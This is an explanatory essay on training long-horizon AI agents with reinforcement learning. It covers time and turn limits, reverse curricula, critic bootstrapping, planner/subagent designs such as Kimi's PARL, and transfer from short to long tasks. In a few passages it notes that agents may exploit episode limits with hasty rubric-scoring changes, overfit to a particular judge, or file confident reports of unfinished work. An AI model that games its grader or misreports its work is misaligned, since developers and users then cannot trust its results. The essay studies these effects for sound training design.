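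A shared time limit prevents one slow episode from delaying the rest, but most episodes then end at the same moment. They queue for the judge, and the machines that generate episodes sit idle. KLong used those machines to start partial rollouts for the next round during grading. It also used a cheaper open model as the judge in training, partly so that the agent wouldn't learn to get high scores from PaperBench's official judge in particular.

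| Stage of KLong's training | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| Before imitation of the split attempts | 38.63 |
| After imitation, before reinforcement learning | 55.92 |
| Reinforcement learning with a 2-hour limit | 57.29 |
| Limit raised to 4 hours | 58.65 |
| Limit raised to 6 hours | 62.59 |

These results don't show how much of the improvement came from longer limits and how much from more training. The model with the 6-hour limit had already trained with shorter limits, and the published comparison doesn't include a model that got the same amount of extra training at the 2-hour limit.

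The scores are also noisy. Between the start and end of reinforcement learning, scores rose on 14 of the 20 papers and fell on 6. On one paper, the score went from 42.57 to 1.30, then to 35.79 and 35.61. If we treat the 20 papers as a random sample, the total gain of 6.67 points has a standard error of about 3. Reinforcement learning probably helped, but none of the three steps produced a gain much larger than its standard error.

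Gains on other benchmarks were small. The agent solved 314 of 500 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, up from 304 before reinforcement learning, and 8 of 48 on Terminal-Bench Hard, up from 7. On SEC-bench, a set of security tasks, it solved 23 of 300, up from 15. Chance could account for any of these differences. SWE-bench tasks are also much shorter than PaperBench's, so they are a poor test of whether longer limits help. MLE-bench is a better test because its machine-learning competitions involve long experiments. The agent placed above the median in 6 of 22 competitions, up from 5.

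### Growing turn limits

Other developers limit the number of turns instead of the hours. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ScalingInter-RL, which starts with a low limit and raises it in stages. In experiments with a search agent, a fixed limit of 10 turns made training unstable, and the agent began to repeat useless actions. A fixed limit of 5 turns was stable but limited the agent's score. Xi and colleagues therefore raised the limit from 5 to 8 and then to 10, with 100 training steps between changes.

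A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 38.3% of the test questions correctly, compared with 34.0% without the schedule. Six other schedules gave scores between 36.8% and 39.1%, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on the exact settings. But the highest limit in any of them was 15 turns, fewer than half the turns in the running example's short episode.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, provide the kind of comparison that KLong lacks. They trained models with fixed and growing limits for the same 200 steps, so extra training steps can't explain the differences. They also tested their own method, which adjusts the limit K according to how long successful attempts take. If 90% of recent successes finished within L turns, the next limit is

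K_new = 0.9K + 0.1(L + 10)

With a limit of 50 and L = 20, the next limit is 48. If L stays at 20, the limit approaches 30. The extra 10 turns let the agent attempt slightly longer solutions than it has managed so far. Without them, the limit could never rise, because no success can take longer than the current limit.

The table shows average success rates on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, and BFCL, which tests their use of software functions over several turns. TTI, an earlier method, also raises the limit in stages.

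| Turn limit in training | AppWorld, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 7B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 56.6% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 65.8% | 60.4% | 64.1% |
| TTI, 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 60.1% | 55.8% | 70.5% |
| ScalingInter-RL, 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 67.5% | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| Elastic Horizon | 39.5% | 77.9% | 71.6% | 73.6% |

ScalingInter-RL beat the fixed limit of 50 in all four comparisons, by 2 to 9 points. TTI beat the fixed limit in only two, so raising the limit doesn't reliably help by itself. Elastic Horizon did best in all four and used up to 25% fewer tokens per step on AppWorld, although its developers ran the comparisons.

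Zhang and colleagues also tried a range of fixed limits. With the smaller model on AppWorld, the best of eight attempts succeeded on about 17% of tasks with a limit of 10 turns and 60% with a limit of 30, but raising the limit to 60 brought no further gain. On BFCL, results stopped improving at 20 turns. A developer whose tasks rarely need more than 30 turns therefore wastes computation by allowing 60. But a low limit provides no learning signal on tasks that need 1,920 turns, because any attempt in these experiments that reaches the limit without finishing scores zero.

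Grading unfinished work avoids these zeros but can reward the wrong strategy. Suppose a quick design earns 30% of the rubric's points after two hours and 60% after eight, while a careful design earns 20% after two hours and 90% after eight. Training with a two-hour limit favours the quick design. KLong's published example prompt includes an instruction to spend 12 hours on the task. If the training prompt included the same instruction, an agent that planned well for 12 hours could have scored badly when the harness stopped it after two.

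An agent can also learn to exploit the limit. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop as far as possible in a fixed time, and gave it the remaining time as an input. It learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained some distance, and the fall brought no penalty because the episode was over. A coding agent might similarly finish with hasty changes that earn rubric points but make the program harder to complete.

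### Starting from a saved midpoint

A developer can instead start the agent partway through a task. In a reverse curriculum, the agent first practises from a point close to success. Each time it succeeds often enough, the developer moves the starting point earlier, until the agent starts from the beginning.

Carlos Florensa and colleagues used this method in 2017 to train simulated robots, starting them near the goal and then gradually further away. In 2018, Tim Salimans and Richard Chen applied it to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play almost never earns a reward. They recorded one human playing the game and started the agent near the end of the recording. Once the agent matched the human's score often enough, they moved the start earlier.

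The main benefit of starting partway through is that the agent sometimes succeeds from the beginning of training. At the 1% fatal-error rate used earlier, an agent would almost never complete a 1,920-turn task. If it started 40 turns before the end, it would succeed 67% of the time, and most groups of 16 attempts would contain both successes and failures. Each episode would also take only 10 minutes.

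Starting partway through saves less time as the starting point moves back toward the beginning of the task. Suppose the developer uses 12 evenly spaced starting points, the last at the beginning, with the same number of updates at each. The average episode would take about 4.3 hours, a little over half the full length.

Pardo and colleagues suggest saving more by stopping the episode when the agent reaches a state it already knows well and using the learned value of that state as the result. Each episode would cover only the 40 minutes between one starting point and the next. This relies on the learned values being accurate.

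Zhiheng Xi and colleagues, who later worked on ScalingInter-RL, applied reverse curricula in 2024 to language models solving reasoning problems such as mathematics. They gave the model the opening steps of a correct solution, had it write the rest, and gave it fewer steps as training went on.

For a coding agent, the developer must save the sandbox as well as the text, as with the fresh continuations described earlier. Restoring the midpoint fully also requires the harness's own records, such as the remaining budget and any archive the agent can search, and anything the agent changed outside the sandbox, such as an account on a website. Changes outside the sandbox may be impossible to restore, but saving the rest is usually practical. If each sandbox has 8 GB of memory, saving all of it at 12 points takes 96 GB per task, or about 6 TB for the 64 tasks in an update. Saving only the memory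 in use would take far less. The model must also process the saved context again, which costs at most $0.60 for 200,000 tokens at K3's list price, and all 16 attempts can share the result.

Choosing the midpoints is harder. If they all come from successful attempts, the agent always starts with a sound plan and working code. It never practises with the bad plans and half-broken code that it would often produce in its own first hours. It may therefore do well from the saved midpoints but fail when it has to start from the beginning. The problem is worse when the midpoints come from a stronger model or a person, because the agent would rarely have reached those states itself.

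A developer can reduce this problem by also saving midpoints from the current agent's failed attempts, as long as the task is still possible from there. This gives the agent practice recovering from mistakes. But an episode that starts at a midpoint doesn't include the agent's earlier decisions, so the update can't directly make a bad early plan less likely. Some episodes must start at the beginning to do that.

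### Letting a critic estimate the rest

The earlier section on credit used critics to judge individual actions. A critic can also replace the unfinished part of an episode. If the agent stops after n turns, the training program adds up the rewards so far and uses the critic's prediction for the rest:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the rewards from those turns, sₙ is the situation where the agent stopped, and V(sₙ) is the critic's prediction of the rewards still to come. The discount γ is at most 1 and reduces the weight of later rewards. G is the n-step target, and using a prediction in place of future rewards is called bootstrapping.

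Suppose a grader gives 0.2 points for a program that compiles and another 0.8 for completing the task. At the start, the critic predicts a total of 0.4. After two hours the program compiles, and the critic predicts another 0.5 for the rest of the task. With γ = 1, the target is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, and the two hours of work have an advantage of 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3.

If the training program treated the two-hour limit as the real end of the task, it would count the future rewards as zero. The target would be 0.2 and the advantage −0.2, so the update would discourage a good start. Pardo and colleagues therefore argue that the target should include the critic's prediction when the developer stops the episode, but not when the task itself ends because the agent has finished or has failed beyond recovery, since no future rewards remain.

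They tested this rule on the hopping robot. With bootstrapping at the time limit, the robot learned from training episodes of a few hundred steps to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Standard PPO, which treated the limit as a real ending, did much worse. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found significant improvements from bootstrapping at time limits, especially for simulated robots that often reached the limit.

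The rule doesn't apply if the limit is part of the task. If a user gives an agent two hours, work it could have done in the third hour has no value. The agent should then know how much time it has left. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which an agent earns 1 point for jumping but loses 1 point on every later step. An agent that knows how much time is left can wait and jump on the last step, but one that doesn't can do no better than never jumping.

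Hopping is unusually easy to learn from short episodes because the robot earns rewards throughout, and its situation after a million steps is much like its situation after a hundred. A coding task may be completely different in its seventh hour than in its second. If the only reward comes at the end and every episode stops after two hours, no episode reaches a final score and the critic has nothing to learn from.

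The developer therefore needs some complete episodes. If one episode in ten runs for the full eight hours and the rest stop after two, the average is 2.6 hours, and the running time per update falls from 8,192 hours to about 2,660. The developer can update the agent without waiting for the complete episodes, and use them to train the critic when they finish. But their scores then reflect how well an older version of the agent finished the task, so the critic may underestimate what the current version could do.

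Bootstrapping is most useful for tasks that take weeks. As calculated earlier, waiting for final scores from two-week episodes allows only one update every 42 hours, even with a policy lag of eight. If the critic supplied an estimate after every eight hours of work, the same lag would allow one update an hour. After each estimate, the agent could continue from where it stopped. Chengxi Taylor recommends bootstrapping for such cases in AI Engineer's *Scaling to Long Horizons*. She warns that it makes training depend on the critic's errors, and gives no measurements of how well it works.

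### How the critic's errors accumulate

A complete episode's score is an unbiased measure of how well the agent does, but it includes the randomness of all 1,920 turns. A target based on 480 turns includes the randomness of only a quarter as many turns, so the gradient would have roughly a quarter of the variance under the bound derived earlier. But any error in the critic's estimate also affects the update. In the example above, if the remaining work was really worth 0.3 points instead of 0.5, the advantage should have been +0.1 instead of +0.3. Running more episodes reduces noise, but it doesn't remove a consistent error in the critic's estimates.

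The problem gets worse if the critic also learns from its own predictions. Its estimate for the second hour then depends on its estimate for the fourth, which depends on its estimate for the sixth. With segments of 480 turns, three such predictions separate the start of the task from the final score. With segments of 64 turns there are 29, and with single turns there are 1,919. If each prediction is too high by 0.01 relative to the one it learned from, the estimate at the start is too high by 0.03 with 480-turn segments, by 0.29 with 64-turn segments, and by about 19 with single turns, which is far more than the whole range of possible scores.

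*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect with a version of the combination lock. Each correct choice moves the agent forward one position, and a wrong one sends it back to the start. The paper compared 1-step and 64-step targets on locks with 256 to 4,096 positions. As the locks got longer, performance fell faster with 1-step targets.

With 1-step targets, each prediction agreed with the next about as well as it did with 64-step targets, but the predictions were much further from the true values. A developer who checks only whether the critic's predictions are consistent with one another would miss these errors. The errors were larger at positions further from the goal, and larger networks and different training settings reduced them little or not at all.

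Park and colleagues then tested learning methods on four difficult tasks for simulated robots, such as moving eight cubes into place. The robots learned from fixed recordings of up to a billion steps, without running new episodes. Standard methods often stopped improving well short of full success, however much data they had. Replacing 1-step targets with n-step ones substantially improved one of these methods on many of the tasks, without changing the network size. A method that also divided the tasks into subgoals was the only one to make real progress on all four, but no method mastered them all.

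Here, "reducing the horizon" means reducing the number of predictions between an action and the final result, so these results are sometimes hard to relate to training on shorter episodes. Park and colleagues reduced that number by making each segment longer. For an eight-hour task, their evidence favours a few long segments over many short ones, which limits how much waiting a developer can avoid.

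The size of the effect may differ for language models, because Park and colleagues used much smaller networks trained from scratch, while a language-model critic starts with a lot of relevant knowledge. The n-step methods in that study also assume that the recorded behaviour is close to optimal within each segment. An agent that learns from its own recent episodes mostly avoids this assumption, although policy lag brings some of the problem back. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that researchers have paid too little attention to the effects of shortening the horizon itself, regardless of the algorithm.

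### A mistake whose cost comes late

Suppose that in the first hour, an agent chooses a date format that can't represent years before 1970. This saves ten minutes, but in the seventh hour the agent discovers that some of the data are older and has to rewrite half the program.

If training stops every episode after two hours and grades the unfinished work, the choice looks good because the agent has written more code by then, so the update reinforces that choice. The mistake shows up only if the limit extends past the seventh hour.

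If an episode starts in the sixth hour of the task, the agent encounters the problem and may become good at the rewrite. But it made the choice before the episode began, so the update doesn't make that choice less likely next time.

A critic can lower its estimate after two hours only if it has learned from complete episodes that such formats cause trouble, and only if its input shows which format the agent chose. If the agent's last summary left out the date format, the critic has no basis for predicting a problem. If one episode in ten is complete, about 102 of the 1,024 episodes in each update would run past the seventh hour. That is probably enough for the critic to learn about a common mistake, but a rare one might appear in only a few of them, among many other reasons for failure.

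## Dividing long tasks into subtasks

Shortened episodes leave out either the end of a task or its beginning. A developer can keep both by dividing the task into subtasks. One policy chooses the next subtask, and another carries it out.

### Options

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) gave this idea its standard form by defining an option, a way of acting that can last for many steps. An option has three parts: the situations in which the agent may start it, a policy that chooses actions while it runs, and the probability of stopping in each situation. One of the paper's examples is opening a door. The agent can start this option wherever there is a door, the policy is to reach for the knob and turn it, and the option ends when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a high-level policy can choose between single actions and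 longer options in the same way.

The value of choosing an option is the average of the n-step target from the previous section, except that the option's stopping rule determines the number of steps.

With language models, the high-level policy is usually called a planner or orchestrator, and the lower-level one an executor or subagent. The planner writes an assignment, such as "find out why the login test fails." The executor works until it finishes or runs out of turns, then returns a short report.

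In the running example, the 1,920 turns could become 48 subtasks of 40 turns each. The planner then makes 48 decisions instead of 1,920. If a critic learns from its own predictions at each of these decisions, 47 predictions separate the start from the final score instead of 1,919. With the earlier error of 0.01 per prediction, the estimate at the start would be too high by 0.47 instead of 19, but 0.47 is still nearly half the range of possible scores.

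The noise falls too. Under the earlier assumptions, an update on long episodes needs 49,152 episodes to be as accurate as an update on 1,024 short ones. A planner with 48 decisions would need about 1,229, which would reduce the cost of generation from $2.1 million to about $53,000. This assumes the true gradient stays the same size. It would be smaller if the result depended mostly on how well the executor worked, because the planner's choices would then matter little.

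The executor gets a score after 40 turns, as in the short example. A batch of 1,024 long episodes contains 49,152 subtasks, but they don't form ready-made groups, because each episode has its own plan and half-finished program. For group-relative training, the developer has to save the sandbox at the start of a subtask and run several attempts from that saved state.

The simplest approach is to train the planner and executor separately. The developer first trains the executor on saved subtasks, at about $920 per update, then fixes its weights and trains the planner on complete tasks, at about $44,000 per update. If 90 executor updates and 10 planner updates improved the agent as much as 100 ordinary updates, generation would cost about $520,000 instead of $4.4 million. Whether 10 planner updates would be enough depends on how capable the planner already is.

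Imitation can reduce the need for those updates. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the planner gives each subagent an instruction, the relevant context, a set of tools and a model. Supervised training on this step alone raised the success rate on GAIA by 11.5%. This approach requires good plans to imitate.

### A critic for turns and a policy for tokens

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024), an earlier method for language models, uses two levels within a single agent. At the high level each decision is a whole turn, and at the low level it is a single token. A critic learns the value of whole turns from stored episodes. Its estimate of a turn's advantage is the reward for the tokens in that turn, so the low level can train without running the environment.

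A token-level critic passes the final reward back through every token, and errors build up along the way. Zhou and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the squared error of the critic's advantage estimates. For turns of up to L tokens, this bound is γ√L times as large for a token-level critic as for a turn-level one. With γ = 0.95, the factor is about 8 for turns of 64 tokens and about 34 for the running example's turns of 1,250 generated tokens.

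In a game of Twenty Questions, ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a score that took PPO more than 100,000. Some of this hundredfold gain must come from reusing old episodes, which PPO discards, so it doesn't measure the benefit of two levels alone. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, which has about 100 million parameters. ArCHer also leaves the number of turns unchanged, so its critic would still have to handle 1,920 steps in the long episode. Subtasks that span many turns would reduce that number.

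### Training an orchestrator with fixed subagents

*Kimi K2.5* describes the best-documented use of subtasks by a large developer. Moonshot calls the method parallel-agent reinforcement learning, or PARL. An orchestrator model has one tool for creating subagents with their own instructions and another for assigning them tasks. The subagents are earlier versions of the model whose weights stay fixed. The training program treats their reports as responses from the environment and updates only the orchestrator.

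Moonshot kept the subagents fixed during training because a final score is a poor measure of each subagent's work, just as it is of each turn, and because training everything together could be unstable. To save computation, Moonshot began with small subagents and later replaced them with larger ones.

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. Without it, the orchestrator tended to end up doing all the work itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But the orchestrator can earn this reward by creating many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. The last term, r_perf, scores the result of the whole task.

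Like the one-time bonuses discussed earlier, both extra terms can favour the wrong strategy. Moonshot therefore gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so only the final result counts by the end of training.

Moonshot limits the length of an episode by its longest sequential path. At each stage t, the orchestrator takes some steps itself and may start a group of subagents in parallel:

critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t )

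Only the slowest subagent in each group counts toward the length of the path. If the 48 subtasks in the running example took 40 turns each and ran one after another, with one orchestrator step before each, the path would be 48 × 41 = 1,968 steps. Running them six at a time would shorten it to 8 × 41 = 328 steps, or about 82 minutes at 15 seconds per step. If one subagent in every group needed 80 turns, the path would grow to 648 steps, so an even division of the work scores better on this measure.

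With a policy lag of up to eight updates, 100 updates would take about 17 hours instead of 100 hours. The agents would generate about as many tokens as before, so generation would still cost about $44,000 per update, and the developer would need enough chips to run six subagents at once for each episode. The subagents would also need less attention computation, because each starts with a fresh context, as in context folding. Their attention computation would be 48 times that of the short episode, compared with 96 times for a single agent with compaction.

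Moonshot measured finished models, not training runs. On WideSearch, a benchmark that asks agents to collect many facts from different sources, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with larger speedups at higher target scores. On its web page for *Kimi K2.5*, the company describes the same range as a reduction in critical steps, which is not quite the same as clock time. It separately claims an 80% shorter running time in internal tests.

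Accuracy also rose. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single agent 60.6%. But the single agent scored 74.9% when the harness cleared its history whenever the context grew too long, so most of the 18-point difference may come from better use of context, which doesn't require several agents.

Moonshot has since enlarged the swarm. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives limits of 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5, and 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* page lists the same limits as K2.6 for the later K3 version and still credits PARL. At either maximum, subagents average 13 to 15 steps each, so the swarm has grown mainly by adding subagents. In Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, the K2.6 orchestrator itself oversees just 15 steps.

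### Who defines and grades the subtasks

Developers can define subtasks in advance, as Sutton and colleagues do with the door. They then decide what counts as finished, but they have to do this work for each kind of task, and the approach fails when a task needs a step nobody anticipated. In PARL, the orchestrator creates subtasks while it works, which is more flexible, but no test exists for a subtask it has just created.

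For code, the planner can write a test along with the assignment, but if it has misunderstood the requirement, the test will contain the same mistake. A language model can instead judge the executor's report, though it may accept a confident report of work that the executor never finished. Existing tests are more reliable where they cover the subtask, but Snowflake's audit found that many of them accept wrong fixes.

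Accurate grading also helps the agent complete the task. If each subtask succeeds 95% of the time and all 48 are necessary, the whole task succeeds only about 9% of the time. If a reliable test detects each failure and the planner can order one retry of each failed subtask, with the same 95% chance of success, the whole task succeeds about 89% of the time. If the test misses failures, much of this benefit disappears.

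### Parts that do not fit and plans that miss the problem

Subtasks can each pass their own tests but fail when combined. Suppose one subagent writes the code that stores a shop's prices, and another writes the code that prints its invoices. The first stores prices in cents, but the second treats them as dollars. Each writes tests that match its own assumption, so both pass, but every invoice is a hundred times too high. If the subagents are trained only on their own scores, both get full marks and no update discourages the mistake.

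A test of the combined program would catch this error, but it wouldn't show whether the fault lay with the first subagent, the second, or the planner, which didn't specify a unit. Even if such mismatches are rare, a larger program is more likely to contain one, just as a longer episode is more likely to include a rare fatal error.

Moonshot's published swarm tests mostly avoid this problem because they involve searching, downloading, reading and writing. In one demonstration, the orchestrator gave each of 32 subagents one or more video files to analyse, told them where to save their analyses, and built a web page from them. An error in one analysis would barely affect the others. The results are therefore weak evidence of how swarms would perform on large programs, where one wrong assumption can break many parts.

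A bad plan can also produce excellent subtask scores. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a website load faster. The planner assigns 48 subtasks, each to speed up one database query. All 48 succeed, but the pages load no faster because the delay comes from oversized images. The mistake shows up only in the final measurement, after eight hours of work. Subtask rewards can let the executor train with little compute, but the planner still depends on one outcome reward per episode to learn which plans work.

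A planner can limit the damage by measuring the loading time after the first few subtasks and revising the plan. Sutton and colleagues similarly show that an agent can do better than it planned by interrupting an option when a better choice becomes available.

The planner and executor can also become mismatched during training. An executor might learn from assignments that name the relevant file and describe the expected result. If the planner later learns to write "fix the login problem," the executor receives a kind of assignment it wasn't trained on. Freezing the executor's weights lets the planner learn which assignments that executor handles well, though it doesn't prevent the mismatch. The planner may then need more training when the developer installs a new executor. For example, a planner that learned to give a weak executor tiny subtasks would waste a stronger executor's abilities.

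### Separate and joint training

In *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how much coordination and action depend on each other. Three agents play Minecraft, one each for wood, mining and crafting. With no central planner, the agents bid for each turn, and the highest bidder acts. After training coordination and action together, the researchers replaced one or both with the version from before reinforcement learning.

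| Average reward | Initial actions | Trained actions |
|---|---|---|
| Initial bidding | 15.4 | 27.2 |
| Trained bidding | 21.5 | 41.5 |

The two improvements add a total of 17.9 points when made separately and 26.1 when made together. This suggests that each skill works better with the version of the other it trained alongside, but the 8-point difference could easily be chance, because the test used only 32 game worlds and each score has a standard error of 4 to 6 points. The test also mixes parts of one jointly trained system, so it doesn't show what separate training would have achieved.

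In a second experiment, which addresses that question more directly, Xu and colleagues trained the same agents but had them act in a fixed rotation instead of bidding. With the same amount of computation, these agents reached a reward of about 15, compared with 42 for the agents that learned when to act. A rotation suits this game especially poorly because it gives the crafting agent a third of the turns even when there is nothing to craft.

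*From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) compares the choices that Moonshot faced. It starts with a main agent and subagents already trained by imitation, then tests three kinds of reinforcement learning on BrowseComp. Training only the main agent, as Moonshot does, lowered accuracy. Training all the agents with the same team advantage also lowered it, to 71.0%. The third method, LEAD-RL, trains all the agents too, but adjusts each subagent's credit using labels of how helpful its report was. It reached 73.5%.

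The starting model scored between the last two figures, so LEAD-RL improved its accuracy by less than 2.5 points. The time saving was clearer, as the critical path was 39.5% shorter than the starting model's. The labels also support Moonshot's concern about shared credit. When every agent received the same advantage, only 21% of reports were helpful and 14% were harmful. Nearly two-thirds were neither, but they still received the team's credit or blame.

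The result for main-agent training conflicts with Moonshot's report that accuracy rose smoothly under PARL. The two experiments used different models and rewards, and Moonshot hasn't published a comparison with joint training, so it is unclear when fixed subagents are the better choice. Labelling the reports could be cheap, since at K3's list price a judge could read 48 reports of 1,000 tokens each for about 14 cents per long episode. But the judge would need to read more than the reports to notice if one gave prices in cents and another in dollars without stating the units.

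## Whether training on short tasks carries over to long ones

Dividing a long task, cutting it short or starting it late still means training on some version of it. The cheapest alternative would be to train only on short tasks, which would work if a model trained on episodes of length L could succeed on tasks several times as long. In the running example, generation for 100 updates costs about $92,000 with short episodes and $4.4 million with long ones, so a developer who could count on the skill carrying over would avoid nearly all of the extra cost.

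### Three reasons it could work

Training on short tasks might simply make each step more reliable. In the constant-error model described earlier, with p for the chance of success at each step, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s is

H = ln s / ln p

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% lifts the success rate on a 10-step task only from 90% to 95%, but it doubles the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, from 69 steps to 138. If this is the whole explanation, a model's results on short tasks should be enough to predict its results on long ones.

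The model might instead learn to notice and repair its errors. Its success rate should then fall more slowly with length than the formula predicts, and a step that follows an error should be about as likely to succeed as any other. The model can learn this from short episodes only when an error becomes apparent early enough to repair before the episode ends.

Training might also teach a general planning skill, such as deciding what to do first and what to keep track of. Agents should then improve on unfamiliar long tasks even if every step was already easy for them, and the improvement should shrink when someone supplies the plan. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes this as the AI companies' main research bet. They hope that training on millions of checkable tasks will produce agents that can make progress on an open-ended problem for weeks.

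### Long tasks with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a long task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly every model got the first turn right. But without written reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested had made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. Models did almost perfectly when they only had to look up numbers or add two of them, so the difficulty came mainly from keeping track of the total.

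Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, the experimenters replaced the models' earlier answers with correct or incorrect ones. After 100 turns of correct answers, the largest models still made almost no errors. Models made more new errors when the history contained more wrong answers, and larger models were no less affected. One likely reason is that language models learn in pretraining to continue a text in the way it began.

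This is a problem for transfer, because a short training episode never contains a long record of the model's own mistakes. But the effect of earlier mistakes disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing the pattern of mistakes, or that earlier turns may have influenced the models less because the reasoning from those turns was no longer in the context. The first explanation would be a good example of transfer if the training consisted mostly of single answers, while the second would be a benefit of the harness that removed the earlier reasoning.

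With reasoning, models could also do far more steps in one answer. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with a success rate of at least 80%, which implies about one error in 10,000 steps under the formula. Claude 4 Sonnet was next with 432. The experiment didn't train any of these 2025 models, so we can't learn from it how long their training episodes were.

Adding numbers is also much simpler than an agent's usual work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled the same effect, with agents repeating or building on earlier mistakes. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step in such a task was wrong.

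### Training on chains of short problems

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) tested transfer by training a model on tasks of some lengths and testing it on others. They linked school mathematics problems so that the answer to one supplied a number in the next, and rewarded only the final answer. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model for 200 updates on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. The table shows its accuracy on chains of different lengths. The model trained only on single problems was trained with as much computation as the full programme used.

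| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Up to 2 | 85.9% | 56.2% | 28.6% | 12.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Up to 3 | 84.9% | 56.2% | 37.8% | 15.6% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| Up to 5 | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 3.5% | 2.2% |

Training on single problems had almost no effect on chains of problems, but training on pairs helped with chains of three and four. The model trained on chains of up to three did about as well on chains of six as the one trained on chains of up to five. Success on the longer chains was still rare. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 400 chains, so a 2.2% success rate would mean nine correct answers.

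The results also rule out reliability on individual problems as the main cause. If errors were independent, the untrained model would have solved 69% of the pairs, but it solved 35%. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy by 2 points on single problems and by 21 points on pairs. The model must have learned something specific to chains, such as carrying a result forward correctly.

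Even weak transfer can be useful, because it gives the next stage of training some successes to learn from. At a success rate of 2.2%, about 30% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success if all the chains were equally hard. Motwani and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the number of episodes needed for a useful update grows exponentially with chain length when training starts at the full length, but only linearly when each stage adds one problem. Their proof assumes that training on shorter chains does not improve the skill needed at the next position. Their model therefore requires some training at every length, although the experiment found a little transfer without it.

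If an agent's skill carried over to tasks twice as long, a developer could train in stages at 40, 80, 160, 320, 640, 1,280 and 1,920 turns. With equal numbers of updates at each length, generation for 100 updates would cost about $1.5 million, compared with $4.4 million if every update used 1,920 turns. Doing most of the updates at the shorter lengths would save more. Motwani and colleagues also found that a mix with more short chains and fewer long ones could match the results of an even mix, but only with more training computation.

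*R-Horizon* (2025) found much stronger transfer with a larger model. It trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on single problems, pairs, groups of four, or a mixture of one to four, then tested it on chains of eight problems from MATH 500. The last column shows the chain accuracy we would expect from the model's accuracy on single problems if errors were independent. This estimate is approximate because the chains use only problems with whole-number answers.

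| Training | 1 problem | 8 problems | 8 problems, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 93.6% | 11.8% | 59% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% | 70% |
| Pairs | 95.4% | 21.4% | 69% |
| Groups of four | 94.6% | 50.6% | 64% |
| Mixture of one to four | 96.8% | 47.8% | 77% |

The model trained on groups of four problems solved half of the chains of eight, although it was slightly less accurate on single problems than the model trained only on single problems. Training on pairs nearly doubled accuracy on chains of eight, but only to 21%. So training carried over well to chains twice as long as the training ones, and poorly to chains four times as long.

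Part of the improvement may have come from models learning to use a limited answer length better. Before this training, they often reasoned too long on some problems or stopped after answering only a few. Dividing the available tokens among eight problems is a useful skill, but a narrower one than planning.

The two experiments had different results with mixed training. In Motwani and colleagues' version, a model trained on all lengths at once solved 12.7% of pairs, down from 35.1% before training. A result that poor suggests the training run went wrong. The success of mixed training in *R-Horizon* is a reason not to conclude that lengths must always increase in order.

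The models in both experiments also improved on ordinary problems. On the 2024 AIME competition, Motwani and colleagues' model rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, a gain of fewer than two of the 30 problems, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, while training on single problems lowered it to 12.4%. Geometry results got slightly worse. This is some evidence for a more general skill, but it comes from a small model that started with low scores.

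### From chains to agents

When a model solves a chain of mathematics problems, the prompt contains the whole task, and the model can follow the order of the problems as its plan. But an agent has to discover much of its task as it works, and its early actions change what it faces later.

MEM1, MemAgent and the hopping robot, all described earlier, coped with tasks far longer than the ones they trained on. But in each case the later part of the task closely resembled the earlier part, which is often not true of long coding tasks, so these results are weak evidence about whether training on short coding tasks carries over to long ones. KLong's results on other benchmarks are also weak evidence, since it trained on long tasks and most of those tests were shorter.

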